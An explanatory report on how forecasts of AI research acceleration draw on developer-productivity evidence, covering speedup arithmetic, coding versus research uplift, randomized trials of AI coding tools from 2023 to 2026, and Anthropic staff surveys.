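# How forecasts of AI research acceleration have used evidence on developer productivity

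## What the speedup number measures and why forecasts need it

A forecast of AI research acceleration estimates how much faster AI will improve as AI systems take over parts of AI research. Engineers at AI companies already use these systems, mostly to write code, so forecasters have to decide by what factor AI speeds up AI research today and where that factor enters the calculation. Both decisions are harder than they look, partly because people use "2x" or "uplift" for several quantities that differ considerably in size.

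The forecasts come in three kinds. A scenario is a dated story of events with figures attached, such as *AI 2027*, which a small forecasting group now called the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. A takeoff model simulates how quickly AI capabilities rise once AI does a growing share of the research. A growth model uses economists' equations for research output to assess whether the acceleration could sustain itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* is about this question. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do and how much they help their users, published it in July 2026.

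### Time saved on a task

The most direct thing to measure is how long a piece of work takes with AI and without it. Productivity studies usually report a percentage change in time, whereas a forecast needs a speed factor. The conversion is

$$\text{speed factor} = \frac{1}{1 + \text{change in time}}$$

where the change is a fraction, positive if the work takes longer. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, gives the headline result of METR's 2025 randomized trial: experienced open-source developers were 19% slower with AI tools. Tasks that take 19% longer have a speed factor of 1/1.19, or 0.84x. Tasks that take 18% less time have a factor of 1/0.82, which is 1.22x and not 1.18x. The discrepancy is small here, but it grows. Cutting the time by 90% gives 10x and cutting it by 95% gives 20x, so at that end of the range a five-point error in the time saved doubles the factor.

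Averaging speedups across tasks can also overstate the overall speedup. Suppose an engineer has two tasks that each take ten hours by hand, and AI doesn't speed up the first but cuts the second to one hour. The average of the two speedups, 1x and 10x, is 5.5x, but the total time falls from 20 hours to 11, a speedup of about 1.8x.

A measured speedup also depends on which tasks are counted. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) covers seven METR technical staff members' sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and the resulting savings ranged from about 1.5x to about 13x. Those factors apply to the tasks people chose to do with Claude Code, some of which would never have existed without it. They are little evidence of how much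 AI speeds up the rest of the staff's work. Epoch AI, a research institute that used similar estimates for contributors to OpenAI's public Codex repository, treats such estimates as only an upper bound on time saved, because engineers without AI would build less or build differently.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, asking separately how much faster AI made their tasks and how much more valuable it made their work. The two can differ because a researcher might use AI to build a dashboard in an afternoon that would have taken weeks by hand but hardly matters to the project. The median answer was 3x for speed and, depending on the wording, between 1.4x and 2x for value. These are self-reports, and METR suspects that they are too high. Still, the same people gave both sets of answers, and a forecaster who used the speed answer to measure research output would start from a much larger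 number than one who used the value answer.

### From coding to research

Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up engineers' coding, including the coding it helps with only a little. At 2x, the same work takes half the time. AI R&D labor uplift is the broader measure. It covers all human research and engineering work at an AI company, including coding, reading results, discussing work in meetings and deciding what to try next.

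AI safety organization Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a response to Anthropic's claims about its Mythos Preview model, defines the labor uplift more exactly with a thought experiment. In it, a company can give up all AI assistance and in exchange have every technical employee do X hours of work in each hour, without tiring. The labor uplift is the X at which the company would have no preference between the two arrangements. Redwood Research considers X times as many people much less useful than the same people working X times as fast, so the labor uplift is not the same as how many times more employees the company would want in exchange for its AI tools.

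Coding uplift normally exceeds labor uplift because coding is only part of research work. Suppose 100 hours of research work include 50 hours of coding, and AI doubles the speed of coding but nothing else. The coding then takes 25 hours and the rest still takes 50, so the work takes 75 hours in total, a speedup of 1.33x. Even if coding took no time at all, the speedup would be only 2x.

The half-and-half split is illustrative. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in his own name, uses the same share because it is roughly the median of what people he asked find reasonable, and he adds that he is quite unsure of it. He also drops an assumption that the 100-hour example makes silently, which is that researchers go on doing the same mix of work. When code becomes cheap they may write more of it, and some of that code may stand in for other effort. With $c$ for the share of time that went to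 coding before AI, and $g$ for coding uplift, his formula for the uplift of a researcher's whole output is

$$U = \left[c\,g^{\sigma-1} + (1-c)\right]^{1/(\sigma-1)}$$

The remaining symbol, $\sigma$, is the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how readily extra code makes up for a lack of everything else. At $\sigma = 0$ it does not make up for it at all, and the formula reduces to the 100-hour example. At $\sigma = 1$, a case that economists call Cobb-Douglas, the formula becomes $g^c$. Putting in a coding uplift of 2x gives these values:

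| Share of time spent coding before AI | $\sigma = 0$ | $\sigma = 1$ | $\sigma = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.18x | 1.23x | 1.30x |
| 50% | 1.33x | 1.41x | 1.50x |
| 70% | 1.54x | 1.62x | 1.70x |

At this modest uplift, the coding share matters more than $\sigma$ does, but $\sigma$ matters much more when the uplift is large. If coding is half of the work and becomes 100x as fast, the formula gives an overall speedup of just under 2x for $\sigma = 0$ and 10x for $\sigma = 1$. A forecaster could therefore know today's coding uplift precisely and still have very little idea how much a hundredfold coding uplift would speed up research.

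Labor is also not the only thing that research consumes. An experiment that occupies a cluster of chips for a week occupies it for a week however quickly someone wrote the code. AI software R&D uplift takes this into account: it is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up progress in algorithms and training methods, with the company's supply of computing power held where it is. (AI 2027 used the term "AI R&D progress multiplier" for it.) Redwood Research estimates the pace of software progress as roughly

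$$\text{labor uplift}^{0.55} \times \text{experiment compute}^{0.45}$$

where experiment compute is the computing power that goes to research experiments. If both inputs double, progress doubles. If only the labor input rises, to the 1.33x of the example, software progress becomes $1.33^{0.55}$, or 1.17x, as fast. The exponents are a judgment, and Redwood Research finds values from 0.3 to 0.7 for labor somewhat plausible, which would put the result anywhere from 1.09x to 1.22x.

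The speedup in AI progress as a whole is smaller still, because AI also improves when companies train models with more computing power, which faster coding does not provide. Redwood Research attributes about two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one third to larger training runs. On that split, software progress at 1.17x makes overall AI progress 1.11x as fast. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes an even split, counting data, fine-tuning and the programs that companies wrap around a model as software, which gives 1.09x. On these illustrative figures, doubling engineers' coding speed makes AI progress about a tenth faster.

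Redwood Research guessed, with low confidence, that labor uplift at the time of Mythos Preview was about 1.55x, and about 1.75x for research engineering alone. With the same exponent, a labor uplift of 1.55x makes software progress about 1.27x as fast. Using 1.75x as the software figure would overstate the acceleration nearly threefold, as a 75% increase instead of 27%.

Arguments from shares of time have a limit, however. Skeptics of very fast progress often appeal to Amdahl's law, the rule from computing that speeding up one part of a process cannot save more time than that part took. They say that if a task takes 10% of researchers' time and AI cannot help with it, research can never go more than 10x as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) reply in *Takeoff Forecast*, part of AI 2027, that the rule applies only if researchers go on doing the same work. Even if carrying out experiments were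 half the job and AI could not help with it, progress could still more than double if AI chose much better experiments. They also expect abundant coding labor to help researchers get more out of the same chips, through smaller experiments and fewer ruined runs, and they guess that coding about 100x as fast would make software progress about 5x as fast.

The reply is logically correct, but how much it matters for a number that describes the present depends on how much AI contributes to judgment about what to try. In an April 2026 account of Mythos Preview, which Kwa quotes, Anthropic said the acceleration was in engineering execution rather than research judgment. The 100-hour arithmetic is a fair approximation for tools like that, but it becomes less accurate as AI gets better at choosing experiments.

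### The feedback loop

The speedup matters to forecasts because faster research produces better AI, which speeds up research further. If AI instead made researchers 1.2x as productive and the figure never changed, forecasters would need only a small correction. Following this loop requires the concept of effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. A company that trains with ten times the computing power, using algorithms that need only a quarter as much of it for the same result, has raised its effective compute 40-fold. As the AI Futures Project acknowledges, judging whether two models achieve "the same result" requires first choosing a measure of capability.

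Better software raises effective compute, more effective compute yields more capable models, and more capable models do more of the research that improves software. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), also by Kwa, reduces this to two equations. The one for software efficiency $S$ is

$$S'(t) = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta}\, S^{1-\beta}$$

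Here $L$ is human labor, $C$ is compute, $f$ is the fraction of research tasks that AI has automated, and the exponents $\alpha$ and $\zeta$ determine how much extra labor and extra compute contribute. Humans work only on the remaining tasks, so their effort on each rises by a factor of $1/(1-f)$. This factor is the model's version of labor uplift, and it is 2x when half of the tasks are automated. In the other equation, $f$ rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute, $C \times S$, grows, so growth in $S$ leads to more automation, which in turn speeds up the growth of $S$.

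Whether the loop runs away depends on $\beta$, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If $\beta$ is 0.5, then after software has become four times as efficient, the same research effort improves it at only half the previous percentage rate, so research input has to double to keep the pace. AI assistance speeds up progress while the growing difficulty of the problems slows it, and a productivity study provides evidence only about the first effect.

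A model of this kind must also relate effective compute to what an AI can do. Many forecasters have used METR's time horizon for this. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs AI models on the same tasks. It then fits a curve of each AI model's success rate against the time people took. The time horizon is the task length at which the AI model succeeds half of the time, or 80% of the time in a stricter version. A 50% time horizon of two hours means that the AI model completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. It doesn't mean that the AI model works unattended for two hours or saves anybody that much time.

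AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) extrapolates time horizons to find the effective compute at which AI could replace an AI company's entire coding staff, a milestone it calls the Automated Coder. Nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to that milestone. It is also unclear whether each doubling of the horizon should be easier than the last, and METR notes that changing the parameter for this could by itself move the Automated Coder's forecast arrival from 2028 to 2049. Uplift is closer to what forecasters want to know. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, said in the December 2025 post that coding uplift would be a much better trend to extrapolate if the data existed.

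### Three uses of the number

A forecaster can use measured uplift as a starting value, as a point on a trend, or as a check on an earlier prediction. How much a measurement error matters depends on the use.

A forecast can use the speedup number to set the starting state of a simulation. METR's simpler model starts with between 25% and 50% of research tasks automated in January 2026, which amounts to an uplift of 1.33x to 2x. Like the model's other parameters, this range is an educated guess based on earlier timelines models and asking around, not on a productivity trial. The date at which AI automates 99% of the work depends most on $\beta$ and on how quickly capability turns into automation, while the other parameters, including the starting value, have modest effects. Because automation follows an S-shaped curve, getting from 25% to 99% takes only about a quarter more growth in the logarithm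 of effective compute than getting from 50% to 99%.

Trend extrapolation is more sensitive to errors in the estimate of today's uplift. The AI Futures Project now prefers to assume that uplift minus one, the part above no effect, grows exponentially. An uplift of 1.25x then becomes 1.5x after one doubling, 2x after another, then 3x, then 5x. If one forecaster believes today's uplift is 1.2x and another believes it is 2x, their values for uplift minus one are 0.2 and 1. That is a factor of five, which puts the first forecaster 2.3 doublings behind. If a doubling took six months, for example, the first forecaster would expect every later milestone about 14 months later than the second. A single measurement also gives only the current level of uplift. Estimating the growth rate requires at least two measurements, taken in the same way on comparable people, which are hard to get in this field.

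Speedup estimates can be used to check a forecast after it is made. A scenario with dates commits its authors to an uplift for each stage, so once a date arrives, anyone can compare that figure with an estimate of actual uplift. The AI Futures Project has done this for AI 2027, along with checks on benchmarks, revenue and other measures. A company can read its revenue off its accounts, but uplift has to be estimated. The group has since lowered its estimate of uplift at the start of the scenario, so it revised both the baseline and the estimate it compared with that baseline.

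## Randomized trials of AI coding tools, 2023 to 2026

People choose which tasks to use AI for, so comparing work done with and without it can mislead. Randomized trials avoid this problem by assigning AI use at random. Until mid-2025, the best-known trials of AI coding tools all found productivity gains. METR then found that AI slowed experienced developers down. When it tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools, a growing number of developers refused to work without AI.

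### Three early trials

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial of GitHub Copilot, which suggests lines of code and whole functions as a programmer types. The trial took place just before Copilot's general release in June 2022. The researchers hired 95 freelance programmers through Upwork and offered Copilot to 45 of them. Each programmer had to write a toy HTTP server (a program that answers requests for web pages) in JavaScript. The researchers timed them from when they received the project until their code first passed all twelve automatic tests. Pay fell from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours. Programmers with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and those without it took 161, so the Copilot group took 55.8% less time (95% confidence interval 21% to 89%).

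As a speed factor the result is 2.26x, but the interval runs from 1.27x to 9.1x, so the gain could be modest or very large. The averages also leave out people who didn't finish. Thirty-five people in each group completed the task and the closing survey, while 10 in the Copilot group and 15 in the other dropped out. If the slowest people were the most likely to give up, the true gap was probably larger than the measured one. Peng and colleagues also asked participants how much Copilot had helped, or would have helped. Both groups answered 35% on average, although the group without Copilot had seen only a one-minute demonstration. These guesses were below the measured effect, whereas participants in METR's later trial overestimated how much AI sped them up.

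*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) studied developers doing their ordinary work. Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer had each given Copilot to a random subset of developers before everyone else got it. According to MIT Sloan, the companies designed and ran the experiments, and the researchers analyzed the data. They measured completed tasks by counting pull requests, which are code changes submitted for review. Across 4,867 developers, those using Copilot completed 26% more tasks, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points and a 95% interval of roughly 6% to 46%.

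The journal version of *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* adds that results vary across the three experiments. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) cites a related paper by Cui and colleagues, in which weekly pull requests rose by 12.9% to 21.8% at Microsoft and by 7.5% to 8.7% at Accenture, two of the companies. These are effects of having access to Copilot, and some developers with access don't use it, which may be one reason the figures are below 26%.

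*How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey et al., 2024) reports a trial at Google with 96 of its full-time software engineers in the summer of 2024. The researchers wanted a task closer to professional work than building a toy server. Participants started with ten files containing 474 lines of unfamiliar code. They had to add a service that logs messages to Google's internal storage, then update the build and test files until all tests passed. Half of them could use three AI features in Google's code editor, which completed code, adapted pasted code to its new location, and wrote code from plain-English requests. The group with AI took 96 minutes on average, and the group without it took 114.

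The difference between the groups was statistically significant (p = 0.038). After Paradis and colleagues controlled for seniority, daily coding hours and how often people already used AI, their best estimate was 21% less time, with an interval from 40% less to 3% more, and the result was no longer significant (p = 0.086).

Whether experts gain less from AI matters to forecasters because AI companies employ many experts. Less experienced developers gained more in the Copilot experiments, though in Peng and colleagues' experiment the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. At Google, more senior engineers seemed to gain more, but that difference was far from significant (p = 0.71). Employees of companies that make the tools helped produce all three papers, and Paradis and colleagues acknowledge the risk of bias in evaluating their own company's products.

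The results are hard to combine because researchers measure different things. An average of "56% less time" and "26% more pull requests", for example, has no clear meaning, even after converting both to speed factors. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) counted 187 different productivity markers across the literature, while a typical study uses about five. They conclude that AI assistants can help, but that the evidence doesn't yet support simple claims that hold in every context.

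### METR's 2025 trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) designed METR's trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, to avoid weaknesses in this earlier work. Writing a toy HTTP server is unlike most of what developers do, and the AI model has probably seen a lot of similar code in training. Pull requests come from real work, but their number can rise because developers split the same work into smaller pieces. METR therefore had developers define real tasks before anyone knew which condition each would be assigned to, and measured how long each task took.

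The 16 participants were regular contributors to large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their repository for five years, and the repositories averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour. Each developer listed tasks of up to about two hours that the project needed anyway, such as bug fixes and new features, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none. They mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI chat and agent, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens and reported the time they spent, including any rework after code review.

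The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Becker and colleagues estimated the effect with the regression

$$\log T_i = \alpha + \beta\,\mathrm{AI}_i + \delta \log F_i + \varepsilon_i$$

where $T_i$ is the time that task $i$ took, $\mathrm{AI}_i$ is 1 if the task allowed AI and 0 if it didn't, and $F_i$ is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. The fractional change in time is $e^{\beta} - 1$. Including the forecast makes a difference because chance had put slightly harder tasks in the AI group, with an average forecast of 116 minutes against 106. A plain comparison of average times gives a slowdown of 34%, whereas the regression gives 19%. METR puts the 95% confidence interval at 2% to 39% longer.

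The lower end of that interval is close to zero, and the interval widens somewhat if the calculation treats the 16 developers as a random sample of a larger population. The trial is therefore much stronger evidence against the large speedup that people expected than for a slowdown of any particular size. Careless timekeeping doesn't seem to explain the result, because on the tasks with usable recordings, Becker and colleagues found a slowdown of 25% when they measured it by the length of the recordings and 24% when they used the reported times.

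The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they thought it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were further off: 34 economists predicted an average cut of 39%, and 54 machine learning specialists predicted 38%. A 20% cut would mean working at 1.25x speed, but the measured speed was 0.84x, so the developers overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5. This factor is a weak basis for correcting other people's self-reports, because it comes from 16 people using one generation of tools, and the Upwork freelancers erred in the opposite direction.

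The developers' forecasts of how long tasks would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. On the third of tasks where they had forecast the largest savings, AI didn't slow them down. They had some idea of which tasks suited AI, but they were wrong about whether it helped on average. The trial doesn't explain why. In Davison's *Does AI really make coding faster?*, Nate Rush, who led the trial with Joel Becker, leaves that question to future work.

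### Possible causes of the slowdown

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. One is overconfidence. Developers could have stopped using AI if they had noticed that it slowed them down, but they believed it was saving them time. Another is that they knew their projects extremely well, and the slowdown was larger on the kinds of tasks they already had a lot of experience with. AI also did worse in large, complicated codebases, and it lacked unwritten knowledge, such as why a strange-looking line is still needed for old data. Finally, it was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the code changes Cursor generated, and on tasks that allowed AI they spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output.

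The evidence was mixed or missing for ten more explanations. One was that the developers lacked practice with Cursor, which only 44% had used before. The slowdown didn't clearly shrink over the first 50 hours of use. The one developer with more than 50 hours appeared to be about 25% faster with AI, which suggested that skill might matter a great deal. After publication, a second developer told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours before the trial. AI had slowed that developer down, and counting both developers brings the estimated speedup for experienced users to roughly zero.

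Developers may also have done more work on each task with AI. They wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast time, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.16), and longer code isn't necessarily more useful. Developers who reported expanding their tasks showed less slowdown, which counts against extra work as an explanation for the slowdown.

The remaining six explanations looked unlikely, including an unfamiliar code editor, developers breaking the rules, and outdated models. METR regards the whole analysis as speculative because 246 tasks are too few to compare subgroups reliably.

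Becker and colleagues also caution against concluding that AI fails to speed up most software developers, or people in other kinds of work. They consider their results compatible with large gains on new projects or in unfamiliar code, and they don't rule out gains for the same developers with more practice, better prompting or later models. Most of the tasks date from February and March 2025. Even then, in preliminary tests on some of the same repositories, agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution on their own, but usually left out required tests and documentation.

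### The follow-up and its missing developers

Becker and colleagues listed 20 explanations in the first version of the paper, released in July 2025. They later added another, that people who rely heavily on AI might have declined to take part. No one had raised this during recruitment, but one participant said afterwards that they would probably not join another such study because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. People declining to take part for this reason became the main problem in the follow-up study.

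METR began the second experiment in August 2025, and Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported on it the following February in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Ten developers returned from the first trial and 47 new ones joined, from a wider mix of projects, including smaller and newer ones. Together they provided data on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. METR again randomized each task but paid developers $50 an hour instead of $150.

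The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. These estimates correspond to speedups of 1.22x and 1.04x, and forecasters have since used the range from 1.04x to 1.2x. Both intervals are consistent with no effect. The evidence for a change since the first trial is stronger than the evidence for a speedup in either group. If the 19% slowdown and the 18% time saving are treated as independent, their difference is a little over twice its standard error. But only 10 of the original 16 developers came back, and those who liked AI most had the strongest reason to stay away. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

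Developers who refuse to work without AI are presumably the ones who expect to gain most from it, so their absence lowers the estimate. Of those who did take part, between 30% and 50% told METR that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand, and AI cuts three of them to one hour but does nothing for the other seven. AI then reduces the total from 100 hours to 73, a speedup of 1.37x. If the developer withholds those three tasks, the measured speedup is 1x. The lower pay probably made both kinds of selection worse, since it gave people less reason to accept working by hand. METR considers its estimates a likely lower bound for these developers, but says selection seems to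 affect only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias.

Unfinished tasks may also make AI look less helpful than it is. Some developers were less likely to complete tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one completed none of those tasks. If developers gave up on the tasks that were slowest by hand, the completed tasks would make working without AI look faster than it is.

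The direction of the timing error is less clear. Developers who use agents often work on an unrelated task while they wait. Counting the wait as time spent on the first task overstates how long the AI-assisted work took and so understates the speedup. If developers count only the minutes they spent writing instructions, they may leave out time lost switching between tasks, which would overstate the speedup. METR calls the times unreliable for developers who run several agents at once, but considers this a less severe problem than selection.

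Time saved can also differ from value gained, as in METR's survey of technical workers. Some developers said that the quality of their code, or the number of tests and amount of documentation, differed between the two conditions. Comparing times understates the benefit if AI-assisted work had more tests, and overstates it if the code was worse. Others said that agents had changed which tasks they attempted, so in their case the measured savings could exaggerate the benefit.

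An outside reanalysis supports METR's view of the withheld tasks. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speedup of 6% across the whole sample but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. In the 2025 trial, the slowdown was also smaller on tasks with larger forecast savings. If expected savings predict real ones, withholding the most promising tasks lowers the average measured speedup. The 12% estimate covers only tasks that developers were willing to submit, so it doesn't show how large the savings on the withheld tasks would have been.

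### Comparing two models

METR considered several ways around the problem. More people might follow the rules in shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay. Randomly assigning each developer to use AI for all tasks or none would reduce the incentive to withhold particular tasks, but even more people would refuse to join and the estimates would be less precise. A third option was to give everyone the same task, as Peng and colleagues and Google had done.

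METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) describes a pilot of this last approach in which nobody had to work without AI. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Participants had eight hours of active working time to shorten the running time of a script for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing AI model. With Fable 5, they needed about 4.4 hours to match what participants with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8x. METR published the pilot as a research note, which it reviews less thoroughly than its research posts.

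The 1.8x figure compares Fable 5 with Opus 4.6, not with working by hand. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.2x as fast on this task as they would be without AI, Fable 5 would make them about 2.2x as fast. If Opus 4.6 made them 3x as fast, Fable 5 would make them 5.4x as fast. The ratio also depends on the chosen performance target. The first improvements to a slow script are often easier than later ones, so the time the two models need to reach an easier target could differ by more or less than 1.8x.

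### What carries over to an AI company

The table converts the results of the trials that compared work with and without AI into speed factors.

| Trial | Participants | Speed factor | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 95 freelancers | 2.26x | 1.27x to 9.1x |
| Cui and colleagues | 4,867 company developers | 1.26x | 1.06x to 1.46x |
| Paradis and colleagues | 96 Google engineers | 1.27x | 0.97x to 1.67x |
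| Becker and colleagues | 16 open-source developers | 0.84x | 0.72x to 0.98x |
| METR, follow-up | 10 returning developers | 1.22x | 0.92x to 1.61x |
| METR, follow-up | 47 new developers | 1.04x | 0.92x to 1.18x |

The experiment by Peng and colleagues applies to small programs written from scratch, which are only part of an AI company's coding. Cui and colleagues studied a broad range of corporate developers, but the tool completed code as they typed, so the result is weak evidence about agents that carry out whole tasks. Paradis and colleagues studied engineers at a company that develops AI, working in its own codebase, but on code they didn't know and with 2024 tools. The participants in METR's 2025 trial resemble senior engineers who maintain a large system they know well. Code for a new experiment is more like the new projects on which Becker and colleagues think AI could help considerably.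 METR's follow-up gives a probable minimum uplift for its open-source developers in late 2025, and AI company staff may well resemble the heavy users it missed. The comparison of Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 is closest in subject matter, since speeding up a training script is AI research engineering. It can help a forecaster estimate how much uplift grows from one model to the next, but it doesn't provide the initial uplift.

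## Staff surveys and output records at AI companies and other firms

No AI company appears to have published a randomized trial of coding agents on its own research. Google's 2024 trial comes closest, but its tools predate today's agents. In its May 2026 survey report, METR noted that most of the relevant experiments other than its own two dated from 2024 or earlier, while most of the surveys dated from 2025 or later. Forecasters who want a figure for AI company staff using recent tools have therefore had to rely on the staff's own opinions. Redwood Research considers surveys one of the best sources available for models that a company uses internally but hasn't released.

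Nearly all the published figures come from Anthropic. METR's list of earlier surveys of comparable engineers and researchers has four from Anthropic, one from METR's 2025 trial, and none from OpenAI or Google.

### Anthropic's surveys

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, whom it recruited through internal channels and direct outreach. They estimated how much of their daily work involved Claude and how much more productive it made them, both at the time and a year earlier. On average, they put the productivity gain at 50%, compared with 20% a year earlier, and 14% of them reported current gains above 100%. Respondents also estimated that they wouldn't have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work without it.

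Around the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic surveyed staff from among the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code. Their median estimate was 1.25x, according to the AI Futures Project, which treats it as coding uplift. This is lower than the previous figure despite the newer model, but it doesn't mean that Claude had become less useful. The two groups of respondents were different, and a few very high answers can pull an average well above the median.

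Anthropic has since put survey results in its system cards, the reports on a model's abilities and risks that it publishes with each release. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 gives estimates of the "productivity uplift" from using that model. They ranged from 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152% and a median of 100%, as quoted in The Memo's *Special edition* (2026). As speed factors, the range is 1.3x to 8x, the mean is 2.52x and the median is 2x. A commenter on Redwood Research's post puts the number of respondents at 16. In a group that small, leaving out a single 700% answer lowers the mean from 152% to about 115%.

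The highest figure is for Mythos Preview. In that model's system card, Anthropic reported surveying technical staff on the productivity uplift they experienced "relative to zero AI assistance" and finding a geometric mean on the order of 4x. METR describes the survey as a 130-person poll on Slack, a workplace messaging service. A geometric mean gives less weight to very high answers than an ordinary mean does. The geometric mean of 2x and 8x, for example, is 4x, while the ordinary mean is 5x.

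| Survey | Respondents | Speed factor | Statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 132 engineers and researchers | 1.5x | average |
| Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | staff from the 30 heaviest Claude Code users | 1.25x | median |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 16 staff | 2x (2.52x) | median (mean) |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 130 people in a Slack poll | about 4x | geometric mean |

Redwood Research complained that people outside Anthropic couldn't tell what the 4x meant because the card didn't include the question or how long people had spent on it. (Anthropic later gave more detail in the system card for Opus 4.7.) Respondents might have been estimating how much slower last week's work would have gone without AI, or they might have been estimating labor uplift, which is lower if some of that work was only worth doing because AI made it faster. METR guesses that people who answer Anthropic's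 surveys tend to compare times for the tasks they now do with AI, and so overestimate the gain.

A separate Anthropic survey from the same time, about Mythos Preview's strengths and limitations, gave more modest results. Only 1 of 18 participants thought the model could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer. Another four thought it had a 50% chance of being able to after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the participants.

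Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated in a February 2026 podcast that coding models gave "maybe" a 15–20% "total factor speed up", up from about 5% six months earlier. If he meant the overall pace of AI progress, his estimate implies a labor uplift of roughly 1.45x to 1.6x under Redwood Research's formula. The median respondent in the Opus 4.6 survey reported a 2x uplift the same month. The two estimates are compatible if the staff were describing their coding and Amodei was describing the company's progress.

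### Whether a constant bias matters

METR cites its 2025 trial as a reason to doubt self-reports, because the developers misjudged AI's effect even though they had recorded their own times. Employees at a company that monitors AI's effect on its research by asking them could therefore report a speedup that does not exist. METR knows of no other study that has collected self-reports and field-experiment results from the same people on the same metric, so there is little basis for estimating the size of the error elsewhere.

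The AI Futures Project accepts that Anthropic's employees probably overestimate coding uplift, but argues that the surveys still show the trend unless the bias has grown significantly. Between the Sonnet 4.5 survey and the Mythos Preview poll, uplift minus one rose from 0.25 to 3, a 12-fold increase, or 3.6 doublings, in about seven months.

Whether the reply works depends on the form of the bias. If employees always report twice the true gain, the true values of uplift minus one are 0.125 and 1.5, and the increase is still 12-fold. If they instead multiply the true speed factor by 1.2, the true factors are 1.04x and 3.33x. Uplift minus one then rises 56-fold, from about 0.04 to 2.33, so the surveys understate its growth. With the error of about 1.5 times from METR's trial, the true factor in the Sonnet 4.5 survey would be below 1x, and a growth rate could not be calculated. If the bias grows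 over time, the surveys overstate growth. For example, if employees were accurate in September 2025 but reported twice the true gain by April 2026, the true increase was sixfold, and the change in bias accounts for one of the reported doublings.

The bigger problem is that the surveys used different samples and statistics. Anthropic went from surveying heavy users of Claude Code to running a large Slack poll, and from reporting a median to reporting a geometric mean. Starting from the August 2025 average of 1.5x instead of the September median of 1.25x removes a whole doubling.

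Comparing answers from the same people may be safer. The 132 employees in the August 2025 survey put their gain at 20% a year earlier and 50% at the time, so the gain doubled 1.3 times in a year. The 349 technical workers METR surveyed estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3x in March 2025 and 2x in March 2026, which is 1.7 doublings of the gain. They expected only 2.5x by March 2027. Amodei's two estimates imply faster growth, between 1.6 and 2 doublings in six months, but still well below 3.6 doublings in seven months.

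These comparisons are also imperfect. People may misremember how useful last year's tools were, METR's respondents mostly didn't work at leading AI companies, and growth may really have picked up when Mythos Preview arrived. Still, some of the 12-fold increase probably comes from changes in who answered and how Anthropic averaged the answers.

### Why the bias could change

A survey can overstate AI's contribution even if every respondent answers honestly, because people take on more low-value tasks when AI makes them faster. METR gives the example of an academic who spends a tenth of the working week on a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. In a 40-hour week, that is four hours on the website and 36 on everything else. Without AI, the same work would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours, so the academic can truthfully report a speedup of 3.9x, even though the website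 may have added almost nothing to the research. As AI gets better at such tasks, reported speedups will increasingly exceed the gain in the value of the work, which is what matters to a forecast.

METR (2026) found in its follow-up study that agents also make it harder for people to report how much time they spend. This was less of a problem with tools that completed code as people typed.

Surveying people soon after they receive a new model can also inflate their estimates. A commenter on Redwood Research's post observed that people at first tend to think of the tasks that used to fill their days and now go quickly, and haven't yet noticed what will hold them up next. If this effect grows with the size of the improvement, it would have inflated the Mythos Preview figure more than the earlier ones.

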